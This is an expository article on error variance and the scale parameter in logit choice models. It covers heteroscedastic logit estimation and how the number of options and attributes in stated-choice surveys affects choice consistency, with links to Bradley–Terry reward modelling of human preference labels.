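# Task complexity, fatigue and learning as sources of error variance in repeated choices

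## Random error and scale in models of choice

Choice modelling is a set of statistical methods for inferring what people value from their choices. Economists use it to estimate how much travellers would pay for a faster train, or residents for cleaner water. AI developers use nearly the same mathematics to train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. In both fields, each person usually makes many choices in a row. Those choices may become more consistent as people get used to the questions, and less consistent when they tire or when the options are hard to compare.

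Modellers describe such changes through the error variance, the variance of the random part of a choice, which makes people depart from their own ranking of the options. The error variance is hard to measure because someone who picks the better of two options only six times out of ten may see little difference between them, or may see a large difference and choose carelessly, and the choices look the same either way.

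### Two kinds of choice task

A stated choice experiment is a survey in which respondents make a series of hypothetical choices between described options. OECD's *Discrete choice experiments* works through an example by Contu, Strazzera and Mourato, who surveyed 1,200 Italians online in 2014 about a new generation of nuclear power plants. The researchers described every option by the same attributes (distance from the respondent's city, say) and gave each attribute one of a few levels (20, 50, 100 or 200 km). A choice task put together from the study's levels would look like this:

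| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the plant | 50 km | 200 km |
| Reduction in nuclear waste | 30% | 10% |
| Reduction in emissions | 20% | 10% |
| Reduction in electricity bill | 10% | 30% |
| New hospitals | Yes | No |
| Land recovery measures | No | Yes |

The respondent picks A, B or neither. There is no right answer, and a single choice reveals little, so researchers vary the levels over many tasks and many people. The study's levels combine into 576 possible scenarios, so the researchers chose 64 pairs and split them into blocks so that each respondent had eight tasks. About 23% of respondents turned down nuclear power in all eight.

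In *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz reanalysed six longer experiments on goods ranging from orange juice to moose hunting sites. Respondents completed 8 to 16 tasks on paper, generally one to a page, with three to six options in columns.

A preference-labelling task has a similar structure. A rater, a person paid to judge AI responses, reads a prompt and two or more responses to it and says which is best. Each recorded judgement is a preference label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI gathered labels for its InstructGPT models from about 40 contractors. A typical prompt might be "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They could skip a prompt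 if it was very unclear. Two raters from this team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

Unlike a survey respondent, who sees the attributes laid out in a table, the rater has to read the responses and find where they differ. She may also have far more comparisons to make. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons of short video clips. Their contractors judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, taking three to five seconds on each pair and half an hour to five hours in total.

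### Random utility and the logit formula

Analysts of both kinds of data start from the same model. Each option has a utility, its value to the chooser, and this utility has two parts:

U = V + ε

These models treat an option's value to a person as a systematic part, V, plus a random error, ε, and assume that the person picks the option with the highest total. In a choice experiment, V is usually a weighted sum of the attribute levels, whose weights are the coefficients the researcher wants to estimate. McFadden (1972) turned this idea into a practical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had drawn on psychological work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

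The error term can represent either the observer's ignorance or a limit on the chooser's ability. Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments*, define ε as the factors that affect a person's utility but that the researcher has not put into V, so the chooser might be perfectly decided. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, similarly assume that each rater judges deterministically, by her own biased view of the responses, and that the randomness comes from which rater happens to get the pair. Swait and Adamowicz instead treat the error as a limit on the ability to choose, so that a person who makes no effort sees no difference between the options and picks at random. The formulas are the same on either view. Fatigue and difficulty fit more naturally with an error inside the chooser,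 but a measured rise in error variance does not by itself show which kind of error has grown.

To get from errors to probabilities the modeller needs a distribution for ε. The usual choice, made largely for mathematical convenience, is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with independent errors for each option. A positive number μ, called the scale, sets its spread:

variance of ε = π² / (6μ²)

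With μ = 1 the variance is about 1.64. With μ = 0.5 it is four times that, about 6.58. So high scale means little noise, and in these models choice consistency (how reliably choices follow utility) is another word for high scale. The probability that the person picks option i is then

P(i) = exp(μV_i) / Σ_j exp(μV_j)

where the sum runs over all the options in the task. This is the logit formula. Suppose a commuter values the train at 2, the bus at 1 and the bicycle at 0. At μ = 1 she takes the train with probability 66.5%, the bus with 24.5% and the bicycle with 9.0%. At μ = 0.5 the figures are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Her ranking has not changed, and the train is still her most likely choice, but her choices have moved towards an even split. As μ falls to zero each of J options ends up with probability 1/J, and as μ grows without limit she always takes the train.

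With only two options the formula gets simpler. She picks a over b whenever the difference between the two errors, ε_b − ε_a, is smaller than the utility gap V_a − V_b. The difference of two independent Gumbel errors with the same scale follows a logistic distribution, which gives

P(a over b) = σ(μ(V_a − V_b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of turning preference labels into a reward model, which scores each response to a prompt. The developer replaces V with the reward model's score, r, and trains the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is a binary logit model fitted by maximum likelihood, the same method economists use to study choices between trains and buses. The scale μ does not appear in the expression because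 the developer has set it to 1.

### Only the product of scale and utility is visible

Setting μ to 1 loses no information, because μ and V appear in the formula only as a product. With a utility gap of 1 and μ = 1, a person picks the better option with probability σ(1) = 73.1%. Halving μ to 0.5 lowers the probability to σ(0.5) = 62.2%, and so does halving the gap while keeping μ at 1. An analyst therefore cannot tell an unsteady person with a strong preference from a steady person with a weak one, however many choices they observe.

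Lowering the scale reduces accuracy more for choices that start out reliable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a labeller who is right about a pair 90% of the time. If the scale is halved, she is right 75% of the time, as if the two items had been half as far apart in quality.

The 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters is open to the same doubt. Imagine that all the raters had identical utilities and that every pair had the same gap. Each rater would then have to pick the better response about 84% of the time to produce that much agreement, which puts the product of scale and gap at roughly 1.6. That could be a gap of 1.6 at a scale of 1, or a gap of 3.2 at a scale of 0.5. (Real raters also disagree about what a good response is, which muddies things further.)

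Mariel and colleagues explain that multiplying the utility of every option, errors included, by the same positive constant doesn't change which option has the highest utility. Utility has no natural unit, so the analyst has to fix one, and can do so by setting μ to 1. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, warns that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". The noise is still present and is reflected in the size of the coefficients.

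Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, told marketing researchers that two groups with identical preferences will produce coefficients of different sizes if their error variances differ. A group with larger coefficients may care more about every attribute, or it may just answer more consistently. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, still found published papers that overlooked this and whose conclusions about preferences may therefore be mistaken.

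Scale does not affect ratios of coefficients, because μ multiplies both coefficients and cancels. Suppose a model of commuters gives a coefficient of −0.04 for each minute of travel and −0.20 for each euro of fare. The ratio is a willingness to pay of 0.20 euros to save a minute, or 12 euros an hour. A second group with the same preferences and half the scale will have coefficients of −0.02 and −0.10, which also give 12 euros an hour. Predictions of behaviour, however, do depend on scale. If two trains have the same fare and one is 15 minutes faster, the first group takes the faster train 64.6% of the time and the second group 57.4%.

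Scale cancels out of a ratio of coefficients only if noise shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor. If tired respondents stop looking at the fare but keep comparing travel times, the ratio of the time and fare coefficients changes, which a fall in scale alone would not cause.

A reward model has no fare coefficient to divide by, so its scores still depend on the scale. Changing the scale preserves the order of scores within a prompt but changes the distances between them. A developer who treats a small difference in reward as a small difference in quality is therefore relying on the raters' scale as well as their preferences.

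### The assumption of constant scale

Fixing the scale parameter μ at 1 sets the unit of utility, which is harmless. It also assumes that the same unit applies to every person and every task throughout the session, which is a claim about people that could be false.

Researchers on AI training have begun to relax the assumption that all choices share one noise scale. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that direct preference optimization, a widely used method of training language models on preference labels without a separate reward model, makes this assumption. They let the scale differ from prompt to prompt. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, borrow a model from choice research in which the scale depends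 on the rater's characteristics, such as age or gender. The usual reward model is the special case in which the scale equals 1 for every rater. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, part of the choice research behind this work, starts from the argument that some consumers choose more randomly than others.

Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the pair. This caps the probability of picking the better clip at 95% even when the difference is obvious, whereas in the plain logit model the error rate falls toward zero as the difference grows. The assumption is a sensible correction for slips, but it keeps the rate of random answers the same from the first pair to the thousandth.

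There are reasons to expect scale to change within one person's series of choices too, rising with learning and falling with fatigue. The OECD chapter notes that designers of choice experiments have moved towards more complex tasks because these yield more statistical information per answer, but that the added difficulty may reduce precision, depending on whether learning or fatigue has the stronger effect. If the scale μ halved during the series, a constant utility gap of 1 would appear as a 73% preference early on and a 62% preference later. To an analyst who held μ constant, it would look as though the person had come to care less.

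A modeller cannot estimate the level of scale, but may be able to estimate changes in it. If a person's preferences stay the same while her coefficients all shrink by the same proportion, the amount of shrinkage measures how far her scale has fallen. The modeller can then make scale a function of observed features of the task. What changes scale within one person's series of choices, and by how much, is then an empirical question.

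## The heteroscedastic logit model

A heteroscedastic logit is a logit model in which scale depends on observed features of the task or the person. Errors are heteroscedastic when their variance differs between observations. The modeller uses a single set of choices to estimate both the weights people give to the attributes and the effect of, say, an extra attribute on how reliably they choose.

### Deriving the model

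Let n label one choice task answered by one person. The utility of option i in that task is

U_in = β'x_in + ε_in

where x_in lists the option's attribute levels, β lists their weights, and β'x_in is the weighted sum, previously written V. The errors are still independent Gumbel errors, but their scale can now differ between tasks:

μ_n = exp(γ'z_n)

Here z_n lists features of the task, such as its number of attributes or its position in the sequence, and γ lists their effects.

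Swait and Adamowicz get from here to choice probabilities by multiplying every utility in task n by μ_n. Since μ_n is positive and the same for all the options in the task, the best option is still the best. The errors become μ_n·ε_in, and these all have a scale of 1, because multiplying a Gumbel error by a positive number divides its scale by that number. With errors that are alike in every task, the ordinary logit formula applies:

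P_n(i) = exp(μ_n·β'x_in) / Σ_j exp(μ_n·β'x_jn)

If γ is zero, every μ_n equals 1 and the model is the logit with constant scale. All options in a choice must share the same scale, since multiplying their utilities by different numbers can change their order. So z_n can include characteristics of the whole task or the person, but not the price of one option.

The exponential keeps scale positive whatever values γ and z take. A linear function such as 1 − 0.1z would become negative once z passed 10, and the model would then predict that people favour the option they like least. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, apply the exponential to the standard deviation of the error instead of the scale. This reverses the sign of every γ, so a positive coefficient means noisier choices, and interpreting a coefficient requires knowing which version a paper uses.

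The list z_n cannot contain a constant, because a constant γ₀ would multiply the scale of every task by exp(γ₀), and dividing all the weights in β by exp(γ₀) would cancel it. Without a constant, the scale is 1 in a task where every z is zero, and the weights in β refer to that task. If z is the number of attributes, that baseline is a meaningless task with no attributes, so it helps to subtract a typical number, such as four, from z.

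### Reading γ

Suppose the coefficient on the number of attributes is −0.1. Each extra attribute then multiplies scale by exp(−0.1) = 0.905 and raises the error variance by about 22%. Five extra attributes multiply scale by exp(−0.5) = 0.61. With a utility gap of 1 between two options, a person who picks the better one 73.1% of the time in the baseline task would pick it 71.2% of the time with one extra attribute and 64.7% with five.

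For larger coefficients, the change in scale has to be calculated with the exponential. Karim, Craig and Groothuis-Oudshoorn (2022), in *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, asked 380 Dutch adults to judge descriptions of ill health. In some tasks respondents chose between two descriptions, and in others they picked the best and worst features of a single description. The coefficient for choosing between two descriptions, relative to picking a worst feature, was −0.993, so scale was exp(−0.993) = 0.37 times as large, a fall of 63%.

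### Estimation and the test against constant scale

The modeller estimates β and γ together by maximum likelihood. For any trial values, the formula gives the probability of each choice that people actually made. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

LL(β, γ) = Σ_n ln P_n(option chosen in task n)

The software searches for the β and γ that maximize this sum, and it has to estimate them jointly because each depends on the other. The weights in β determine which choices look like mistakes, and a cluster of mistakes in tasks with a high z lowers the estimate of γ. A lower γ implies more noise in those tasks, so a surprising choice in one of them has less influence on β. With γ held fixed, the log-likelihood has a single peak in β, as in an ordinary logit, but it may have more than one peak when both are estimated. Keele and Park warn that models of this kind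 may have trouble converging.

A likelihood-ratio test compares the result with a constant-scale logit fitted to the same choices. The statistic is

LR = 2 × (LL with γ free − LL with γ = 0)

If scale is constant, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients in γ. In a data set of 1,120 choices between orange juices, Swait and Adamowicz let scale depend on entropy, a measure of how evenly choice probability is spread over the options, and on its square. The log-likelihood rose from −1214.0 to −1169.6, so LR is about 89, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two coefficients. The test rejected constant scale in eight of their ten data sets. Hole (2006), in *Small-sample properties of tests for heteroscedasticity in the conditional logit model*, compared several such tests and found that the LR test behaves well in moderate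 samples.

The standard errors are more doubtful. Keele and Park simulated samples of 1,000 yes-or-no choices and fitted a correctly specified heteroscedastic probit, which is the same kind of model with normal errors. The estimates varied 16–27% more across samples than the reported standard errors implied, so effects looked significant too often. Keele and Park then recomputed the standard errors of a well-known study of ambivalence about abortion by repeatedly resampling its data. The number of survey questions on which conflicting values significantly affected the error variance fell from five of seven to three.

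### What identifies γ

The model can separate scale from preference only if β is the same across tasks with different z. To see why, suppose that option A is worth 1 more than B, B is worth 1 more than C, and scale is 1 in easy tasks and 0.5 in hard ones.

Suppose first that the pair A–B appears only in easy tasks and B–C only in hard ones. People choose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 62.2% of the time. A constant-scale logit converts these shares into utility gaps of 1 and 0.5, so it estimates the gap between B and C at half its true size. This error also affects predictions for A and C, which nobody compared. The model predicts that people choose A over C in an easy task 81.8% of the time, but the true figure is 88.1%.

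A heteroscedastic logit would not help with these data, because the model has three unknowns (two gaps and the scale of hard tasks) and the data provide only two choice shares from which to estimate them.

Now let both pairs appear in both kinds of task:

| | Easy tasks: share (log-odds) | Hard tasks: share (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% (1.0) | 62.2% (0.5) |
| B over C | 73.1% (1.0) | 62.2% (0.5) |

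The log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), equal scale times gap. For both pairs, they are half as large in hard tasks as in easy ones. Since the gaps are assumed to stay the same, scale must have halved, so γ = ln 0.5 = −0.69 if z is 1 in hard tasks and 0 in easy ones. With 100 choices in each cell of the table and exactly these shares, LR would be about 5.4, above the 5% critical value of 3.84 for one coefficient, and the test would reject constant scale. With 50 choices per cell, LR would be about 2.7, which is not enough to reject it.

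One pair seen in both kinds of task would have been enough to calculate the scale, and the second pair serves as a check. If the log-odds had halved for A–B but stayed the same for B–C, no single change in scale could have fitted both, and the analyst would have to conclude that preferences themselves differ between easy and hard tasks.

Adding A–C to the easy tasks also fixes the original, lopsided design. Subtracting the A–B log-odds of 1 from the A–C log-odds of 2 gives a difference of 1 for B–C. Choice experiments routinely depend on such links. Exact pairs seldom recur, but the same attributes appear across tasks, and a price difference of 5 euros is assumed to have the same weight in all of them. The design has to vary those attributes at every level of z.

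An analyst can test the assumption of a common β with the same likelihood-ratio statistic. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* describes the procedure for three successive batches of questions. The researchers fit a separate model to each batch and compare the sum of the three log-likelihoods with the log-likelihood of a single model in which the batches share preferences but each has its own scale. A large difference means that preferences also changed between batches.

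A small difference is weaker evidence. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated one group with ordinary preferences and another that chose entirely at random. An analyst who allowed the groups to differ in scale could wrongly conclude that they had the same preferences, because random choosers have coefficients of zero, and multiplying any set of preferences by a scale close to zero gives coefficients close to zero.

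Differences in taste between people can also be mistaken for differences in scale. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalyses snack choices in which people picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Under a logit with one common set of utilities, the first two shares predict 88% for the third. An analyst who attributed the shortfall to a hard comparison would estimate that scale drops to about 0.23 for KitKat against Fruit Snacks. Yet Si reproduces all three shares with four types of people whose preferences never vary, 39% of whom always prefer the fruit snack to both chocolates. In both experiments that Si tested, differences in taste explained such patterns well without any variation in difficulty. The safest evidence on γ therefore comes from the same people answering tasks of differing z.

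### Why ignoring unequal scale biases the coefficients

In linear regression, unequal error variances distort the standard errors but do little harm to the coefficients. If the weights of tall people are more scattered, for example, a regression of weight on height will still give about the right slope. A logit is more sensitive because the analyst observes only which option was chosen, not how strongly it was preferred. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, retraces an argument that Yatchew and Griliches published in 1985. The estimated coefficient is the underlying one divided by the standard deviation of the error, times a fixed constant. If the standard deviation varies between tasks, so does this ratio, and no single estimate is right for all of them.

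In the balanced version of the example, a constant-scale logit averages the easy and hard shares to 67.7% and estimates a gap of 0.74 for both pairs. This estimate is wrong for both easy and hard tasks, and collecting more choices would not correct it. But the two gaps are equal, as they should be. The lopsided design did worse because difficulty varied with the pair. Swait and Adamowicz make the general point that the bias grows when the variables that affect the error variance also appear in utility.

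How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants from the model. Cramer simulated choices driven by two unrelated variables and then left one out of the model, which pushed its influence into the error. The coefficient on the other variable fell from 1.00 to 0.66, but its average effect on the probability of choosing stayed at 0.129. Karim and colleagues found that their model fit much better when scale could vary, but its health values correlated at 0.995 with those from a constant-scale logit. They had expressed all values between 0 and 1, which removes any shrinkage common to all the coefficients.

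Keele and Park's simulations look much more alarming, because an ordinary probit that ignored the unequal variances returned coefficients at half their true size. But the simulated errors were extremely uneven, with a one-unit increase in one variable multiplying their standard deviation by more than seven. A more useful result is that modelling the variance but omitting one of the two variables that drove it made the coefficients about 65% too small, compared with 50% when the unequal variances were ignored. An analyst who mainly wants β may therefore do better with constant scale than with a poorly chosen z.

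### Variables that affect both utility and scale

Some changes to an option alter both its utility and the difficulty of the task. A price increase makes an option less attractive and may also bring it closer to its rivals, so that the choice gets harder. If x is such a variable, its effect on the probability of option i has two parts:

∂P_i/∂x = μ·P_i·(V_i′ − Σ_j P_j·V_j′) + μ′·P_i·(V_i − Σ_j P_j·V_j)

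The primes mark derivatives with respect to x. The first term is the direct effect through utility, the only effect in a constant-scale logit. The second is the indirect effect through scale. Its sign depends on whether the utility of option i is above or below the task's average, weighted by choice probability. A fall in scale moves the shares towards an even split, so options above that average lose share and options below it gain.

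If option A's utility exceeds option B's by 1 and scale is 1, people choose A 73.1% of the time. A price increase that lowers A's utility by 0.2 reduces its share to 69.0% if scale stays the same. If the smaller utility difference also lowers scale by 10%, the share falls to 67.3%. If the new price instead makes the options easier to compare and raises scale by 10%, the share falls only to 70.7%, and a 25% rise in scale would cancel the price effect. So when price affects scale, the analyst cannot determine how demand responds to price from the price coefficient in β alone.

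### Salisbury and Feinberg on choices for the future

If an analyst assumes that scale is constant, a change in scale can look like a change in taste. People who pick several snacks in advance tend to choose a more varied set than people who pick each one just before eating it, and earlier researchers had mostly explained this as a shift in preference. Salisbury and Feinberg (2008), in *Future Preference Uncertainty and Diversification*, proposed instead that choices for the future have more error variance. Suppose someone values her favourite snack at 1 more than the alternative, and her scale is 1 for today and 0.5 for later dates. She picks the favourite 73% of the time for today and 62% of the time for later. Over three independent choices, the chance that she ends up with both kinds of snack rises from 59% to 71%, though her preferences have not changed. In Salisbury and Feinberg's simulations,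 extra variance alone produced effects in line with those that earlier studies had attributed to preference.

They followed this with an experiment, reported in *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* (2010). Participants chose snacks to eat immediately and in one or two weeks. The model that best fit their choices had a larger error variance for future consumption, and adding a taste for variety explained nothing more. The paper warns that researchers who assume constant variance may misjudge the size of an effect or report one that is purely an artefact.

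In their *Discussion* (2010) of the paper, Louviere and Swait thought current and future PhD students should be required to read it. They placed it in a longer line of work on error variability and cited Yatchew and Griliches as well as DeShazo and Fermo's study of task complexity.

Hutchinson, Zauberman and Meyer (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Temporal Inflation Parameters in Stochastic Models of Judgment*, agreed that researchers should model changes in error variance but doubted that it had changed in this case. If people discount the future, a snack for next week is worth less to them today. From choices alone, researchers can estimate only the product of scale and utility, so they cannot distinguish discounting from noise. Keele and Park had made the general point that every heteroscedastic model is mathematically identical to a model with constant variance and a more complicated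 utility function.

Ratings can help separate noise from discounting, because noise should spread them out and discounting should not. Hutchinson and colleagues collected the standard deviations of preference ratings from 16 experimental conditions in earlier studies. If errors were twice as large for future choices, the ratings should have been about twice as spread out. The ratio of distant to near standard deviations was close to 1 in most conditions and never above 1.21. This evidence is not decisive, because the spread of ratings also includes lasting differences between people. If those differences are large, doubling each person's noise barely increases the spread.

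A fall in scale or uniform discounting can only pull choice shares towards 50%. In their other evidence, participants chose between two brands of potato chips, and the share choosing one of them rose from 63% for the same day to 76% for the end of the semester. That difference was not significant at the 5% level, but the accompanying ratings shifted significantly in the same direction. Hutchinson and colleagues concluded that people discount some attributes more than others. This changes the relative weights in β, which no single scale factor can do.

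Salisbury and Feinberg replied in *Temporal Stochastic Inflation in Choice-Based Research* (2010) that a meta-analysis of the same ratings was consistent with their original findings. They also accepted that the effect in their own data could come from noise, a change in utility or both.

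## The number of options and attributes

The number of options in a task and the number of attributes per option are obvious features to include in z, the list of things that may change scale. The researcher sets both, so she can randomly assign respondents larger or smaller tasks and compare how consistently they choose. Experiments of this kind mostly find that extra attributes make choices noisier. Extra options seem to make choices more consistent up to some number and noisier beyond it, though the studies disagree about what that number is.

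### DeShazo and Fermo's study

*Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) was among the first papers to let scale depend on several features of the task at once. It used choices about nature tourism in Guatemala and Costa Rica. The tasks had two to seven options in one study and six to nine in another, with seven to nine attributes, according to a review of research on task complexity in Contu's thesis, *Essays on Choice Modeling* (2013).

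They distinguished the amount of information in a task, meaning the number of options and attributes, from the way it is arranged. They measured the arrangement in three ways: how many attributes differ between the options, the average correlation of attribute levels across the options, and how widely that correlation is dispersed. For example, three parks with eight attributes always give the respondent 24 pieces of information, but if the parks are identical on six attributes, only six pieces can affect her choice.

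Contu reports that error variance was lowest with three options and rose with the number of attributes. It also rose considerably with each of the three measures of arrangement. A model that includes only the number of attributes may therefore exaggerate their effect, because an added attribute usually differs between the options, which also makes the arrangement more complex.

*The implications of respondent attribute processing rules and experimental design on WTP* (Hensher, 2005) describes a later DeShazo and Fermo paper that sets out two accounts of how complexity affects people. In the first, people attend to everything in the task but make more mistakes as it grows, which lowers the scale. In the second, they know that their attention is limited and direct it where it seems most useful. The heteroscedastic logit fits the first account better, because someone who skips the less important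 attributes has changed the weights in β, not just the scale.

Studies of nature tourism often serve to estimate what a park is worth to its visitors, and this estimate depends on scale even when willingness to pay for each attribute does not. In a logit, the expected benefit of a set of options, in money, is

B = (1 / (μα)) · ln Σ_j exp(μV_j)

plus a constant that cancels when two sets are compared. Here α is the utility of one dollar. Suppose that three parks are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a visitor and that a dollar is worth 0.1. Closing the best park then costs her $10.94 if her scale is 1 and $14.12 if it is 0.5. The loss grows as scale falls because the formula treats the errors as real reasons for choosing a park, which the researcher happened not to observe.

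If the errors are mistakes, they add nothing to the visitor's benefit, which is the average of the three parks' utilities, weighted by how often she picks each park. Closing the best park then costs her $8.44 at a scale of 1 and $6.98 at 0.5. So an analyst who finds that complex tasks lower the scale has to decide what the errors represent before she can say whether the park is worth more or less than she thought.

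### A better match, then overload

People pick the best option less often from a larger set even if their scale stays the same. If one option is worth 1 more than each of its rivals, which are all equally good, a person with a scale of 1 picks it 73% of the time against one rival, 58% against two and 31% against six. The constant-scale logit predicts this decline, so it is not evidence of overload on its own. Error variance has risen only if people do worse than the model predicts.

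People might do worse with more options and attributes because each option takes time to read. Someone comparing seven parks on eight attributes may look at some of the parks carelessly or lose track of the ones she read first.

The earlier fall in variance is harder to explain. The usual suggestion is that a third or fourth option makes it more likely that at least one suits the respondent. If she dislikes both of two options, she may pick one for a reason unrelated to the listed attributes. But the logit already gives an attractive option a high V, so a good match raises the scale only if it also changes how she chooses, perhaps by giving her a reason to read the task properly.

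Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues, in *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, found that respondents chose the status quo less often when tasks had more options, and took this as a sign that the options matched respondents' preferences better. The finding is weak evidence about scale, because a new option takes share from every other option, including the status quo. If all options are equally good, going from three to four cuts the status quo's share from 33% to 25% even if respondents choose just as consistently as before.

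The best number of options may also differ between people. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents choose three, four or six options for their remaining tasks, and 30% chose six. Respondents whose earlier choices had been least noisy were the most likely to choose six. An overall optimum of three or five is then an average over people who can handle different numbers of options.

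To look for a turning point, researchers let scale depend on the number of options, J, and on its square:

ln μ = γ₁J + γ₂J²

If γ₁ is positive and γ₂ is negative, scale is highest at J = −γ₁/(2γ₂). With γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = −0.05, for instance, scale is highest with three options. It is 5% lower with two or four options, 18% lower with five and 55% lower with seven. Two and four options give the same scale because a quadratic is symmetric around its peak. Since the same curve is fitted to all task sizes, tasks with six or seven options can influence the estimated difference between two and three. If an experiment has only three task sizes, a quadratic can fit any pattern of scales, so the data do not test whether the relationship is quadratic.

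Contu mentions one exception to the U-shape. A 2003 study of transport choices by Arentze and colleagues found no significant difference in error variance between choices with two options and choices with three. This need not contradict DeShazo and Fermo. On the curve above, a person who picks the better of two options 73.1% of the time at the best scale would pick it 72.1% of the time at a scale 5% lower. Detecting a gap that small would take tens of thousands of choices.

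### Experiments that vary several features at once

If respondents who get more options also get more attributes or more tasks, the researcher cannot tell which of these made their choices noisier. Hensher addressed this with a "design of designs", in which a master plan varies the features of the survey just as an ordinary choice experiment varies the features of a train. Soto, Cherchi and colleagues (2026) have developed a new version of this approach in *A design-of-designs survey framework to analyze information processing strategies in choice experiments*.

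Hensher applied the method to car commuters in Sydney in 2002. *How do Respondents Process Stated Choice Experiments?* lists the 16 surveys to which he randomly assigned them. The surveys had 6 to 15 tasks, each showing two to four new routes alongside the commuter's own recent trip. The routes had three to six attributes, which took two to four levels over a narrow, medium or wide range.

Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied the same five features in a study of travel times and costs and fitted a heteroscedastic logit. All five affected the error variance. According to Contu, the number of attributes had the largest effect, followed by the number of options, whose effect was again quadratic, and then the range of the levels. The number of levels also increased the error variance, but its effect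 was a third as large as that of the number of attributes. The number of tasks had the smallest effect.

Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015) applied the method to environmental valuation in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, with four to seven attributes, up to five options and 6 to 24 tasks. They too found that all five features changed the error variance. Contu, citing a 2013 version of the study, describes the effect of the number of options as quadratic and that of the number of attributes as substantial.

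In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) varied only the numbers of options and tasks, but over a much wider range, with 3 to 12 options per task. Choices were most consistent when there were five options per task and six tasks.

The best number of options was three in one study and five in another. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers counted options. Chung and colleagues counted choosing nothing as an option, so a task with five options may have contained only four products, and choosing nothing takes less reading than comparing one more product. The studies also differ in their goods, attributes and respondents, and none of them gives a reason to expect the same optimum elsewhere.

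Dropout can hide some of the effect of complexity. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to abandon the survey if it had more tasks or attributes, or if its tasks had five options. Those who finished a hard survey were probably more patient or more interested than those who finished an easy one. If so, the hard survey's data would be less noisy than if everyone had finished it.

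The Sydney surveys have a different weakness. Johnson (2006), in *Comment on Revealing Differences in Willingness to Pay Due to the Dimensionality*, pointed out that the number of attributes and the number of options did not vary independently. A count of the 16 surveys shows the problem:

| | 3 attributes | 4 attributes | 5 attributes | 6 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
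| 3 options | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 options | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Half of the surveys with two options had only three attributes, and none had six, so comparing two options with four also means, to some extent, comparing few attributes with many.

In the 2005 working paper, Hensher estimated a separate scale for each of the 16 surveys from 4,593 observations. The estimates ran from 0.60 to 1.04, so the largest error variance was about three times the smallest. He then let the weight on travel time vary with the design of the survey and with how respondents said they had handled the attributes. The range shrank to 0.87–1.19, and the largest variance was less than twice the smallest. Some of the apparent noise may therefore have been differences in how people weighed travel time.

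These 16 scales are poor evidence about options or attributes in particular. They repeat almost exactly in groups of four (1.00, 0.77, 0.65 and 0.61, then 0.98, 0.77, 0.65 and 0.60, and so on), although nothing in the list of surveys follows that cycle.

### Do extra attributes add noise?

In Contu's review, the evidence that more attributes raise the error variance looks consistent. Contu reports the effect in DeShazo and Fermo, Arentze and colleagues, Caussade and colleagues, and Meyerhoff and colleagues. But some later guidance for survey designers cites Caussade and colleagues and Meyerhoff and colleagues as evidence that extra attributes do no harm.

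Caussade and colleagues and Meyerhoff and colleagues each state that all five design features, including the number of attributes, affected the error variance. Contu reports that in Caussade and colleagues' data, extra attributes made choices less consistent, and no other feature had a larger effect. The evidence favours the conclusion that more attributes meant more noise.

However, these studies raised the number of attributes mainly by splitting existing ones, so their tests were narrower than they sound. Some of Caussade and colleagues' respondents saw a total travel time, while others saw free-flowing and congested time separately. Meyerhoff and colleagues divided biodiversity into biodiversity in forests and in the rest of the landscape. In Sydney, the surveys with three attributes gave a total time, a total cost and the variability of the trip time, while those with six split time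 into three kinds and cost into two.

When a survey splits an attribute such as travel time into parts, respondents can add the parts back together. Hensher asked commuters who had seen separate travel times, and 81% said they had added them up. A commuter who saw six attributes may therefore have based her choice on only three, after doing the addition. The extra noise would then come from the addition, and an attribute with new information might add more noise than the split ones did.

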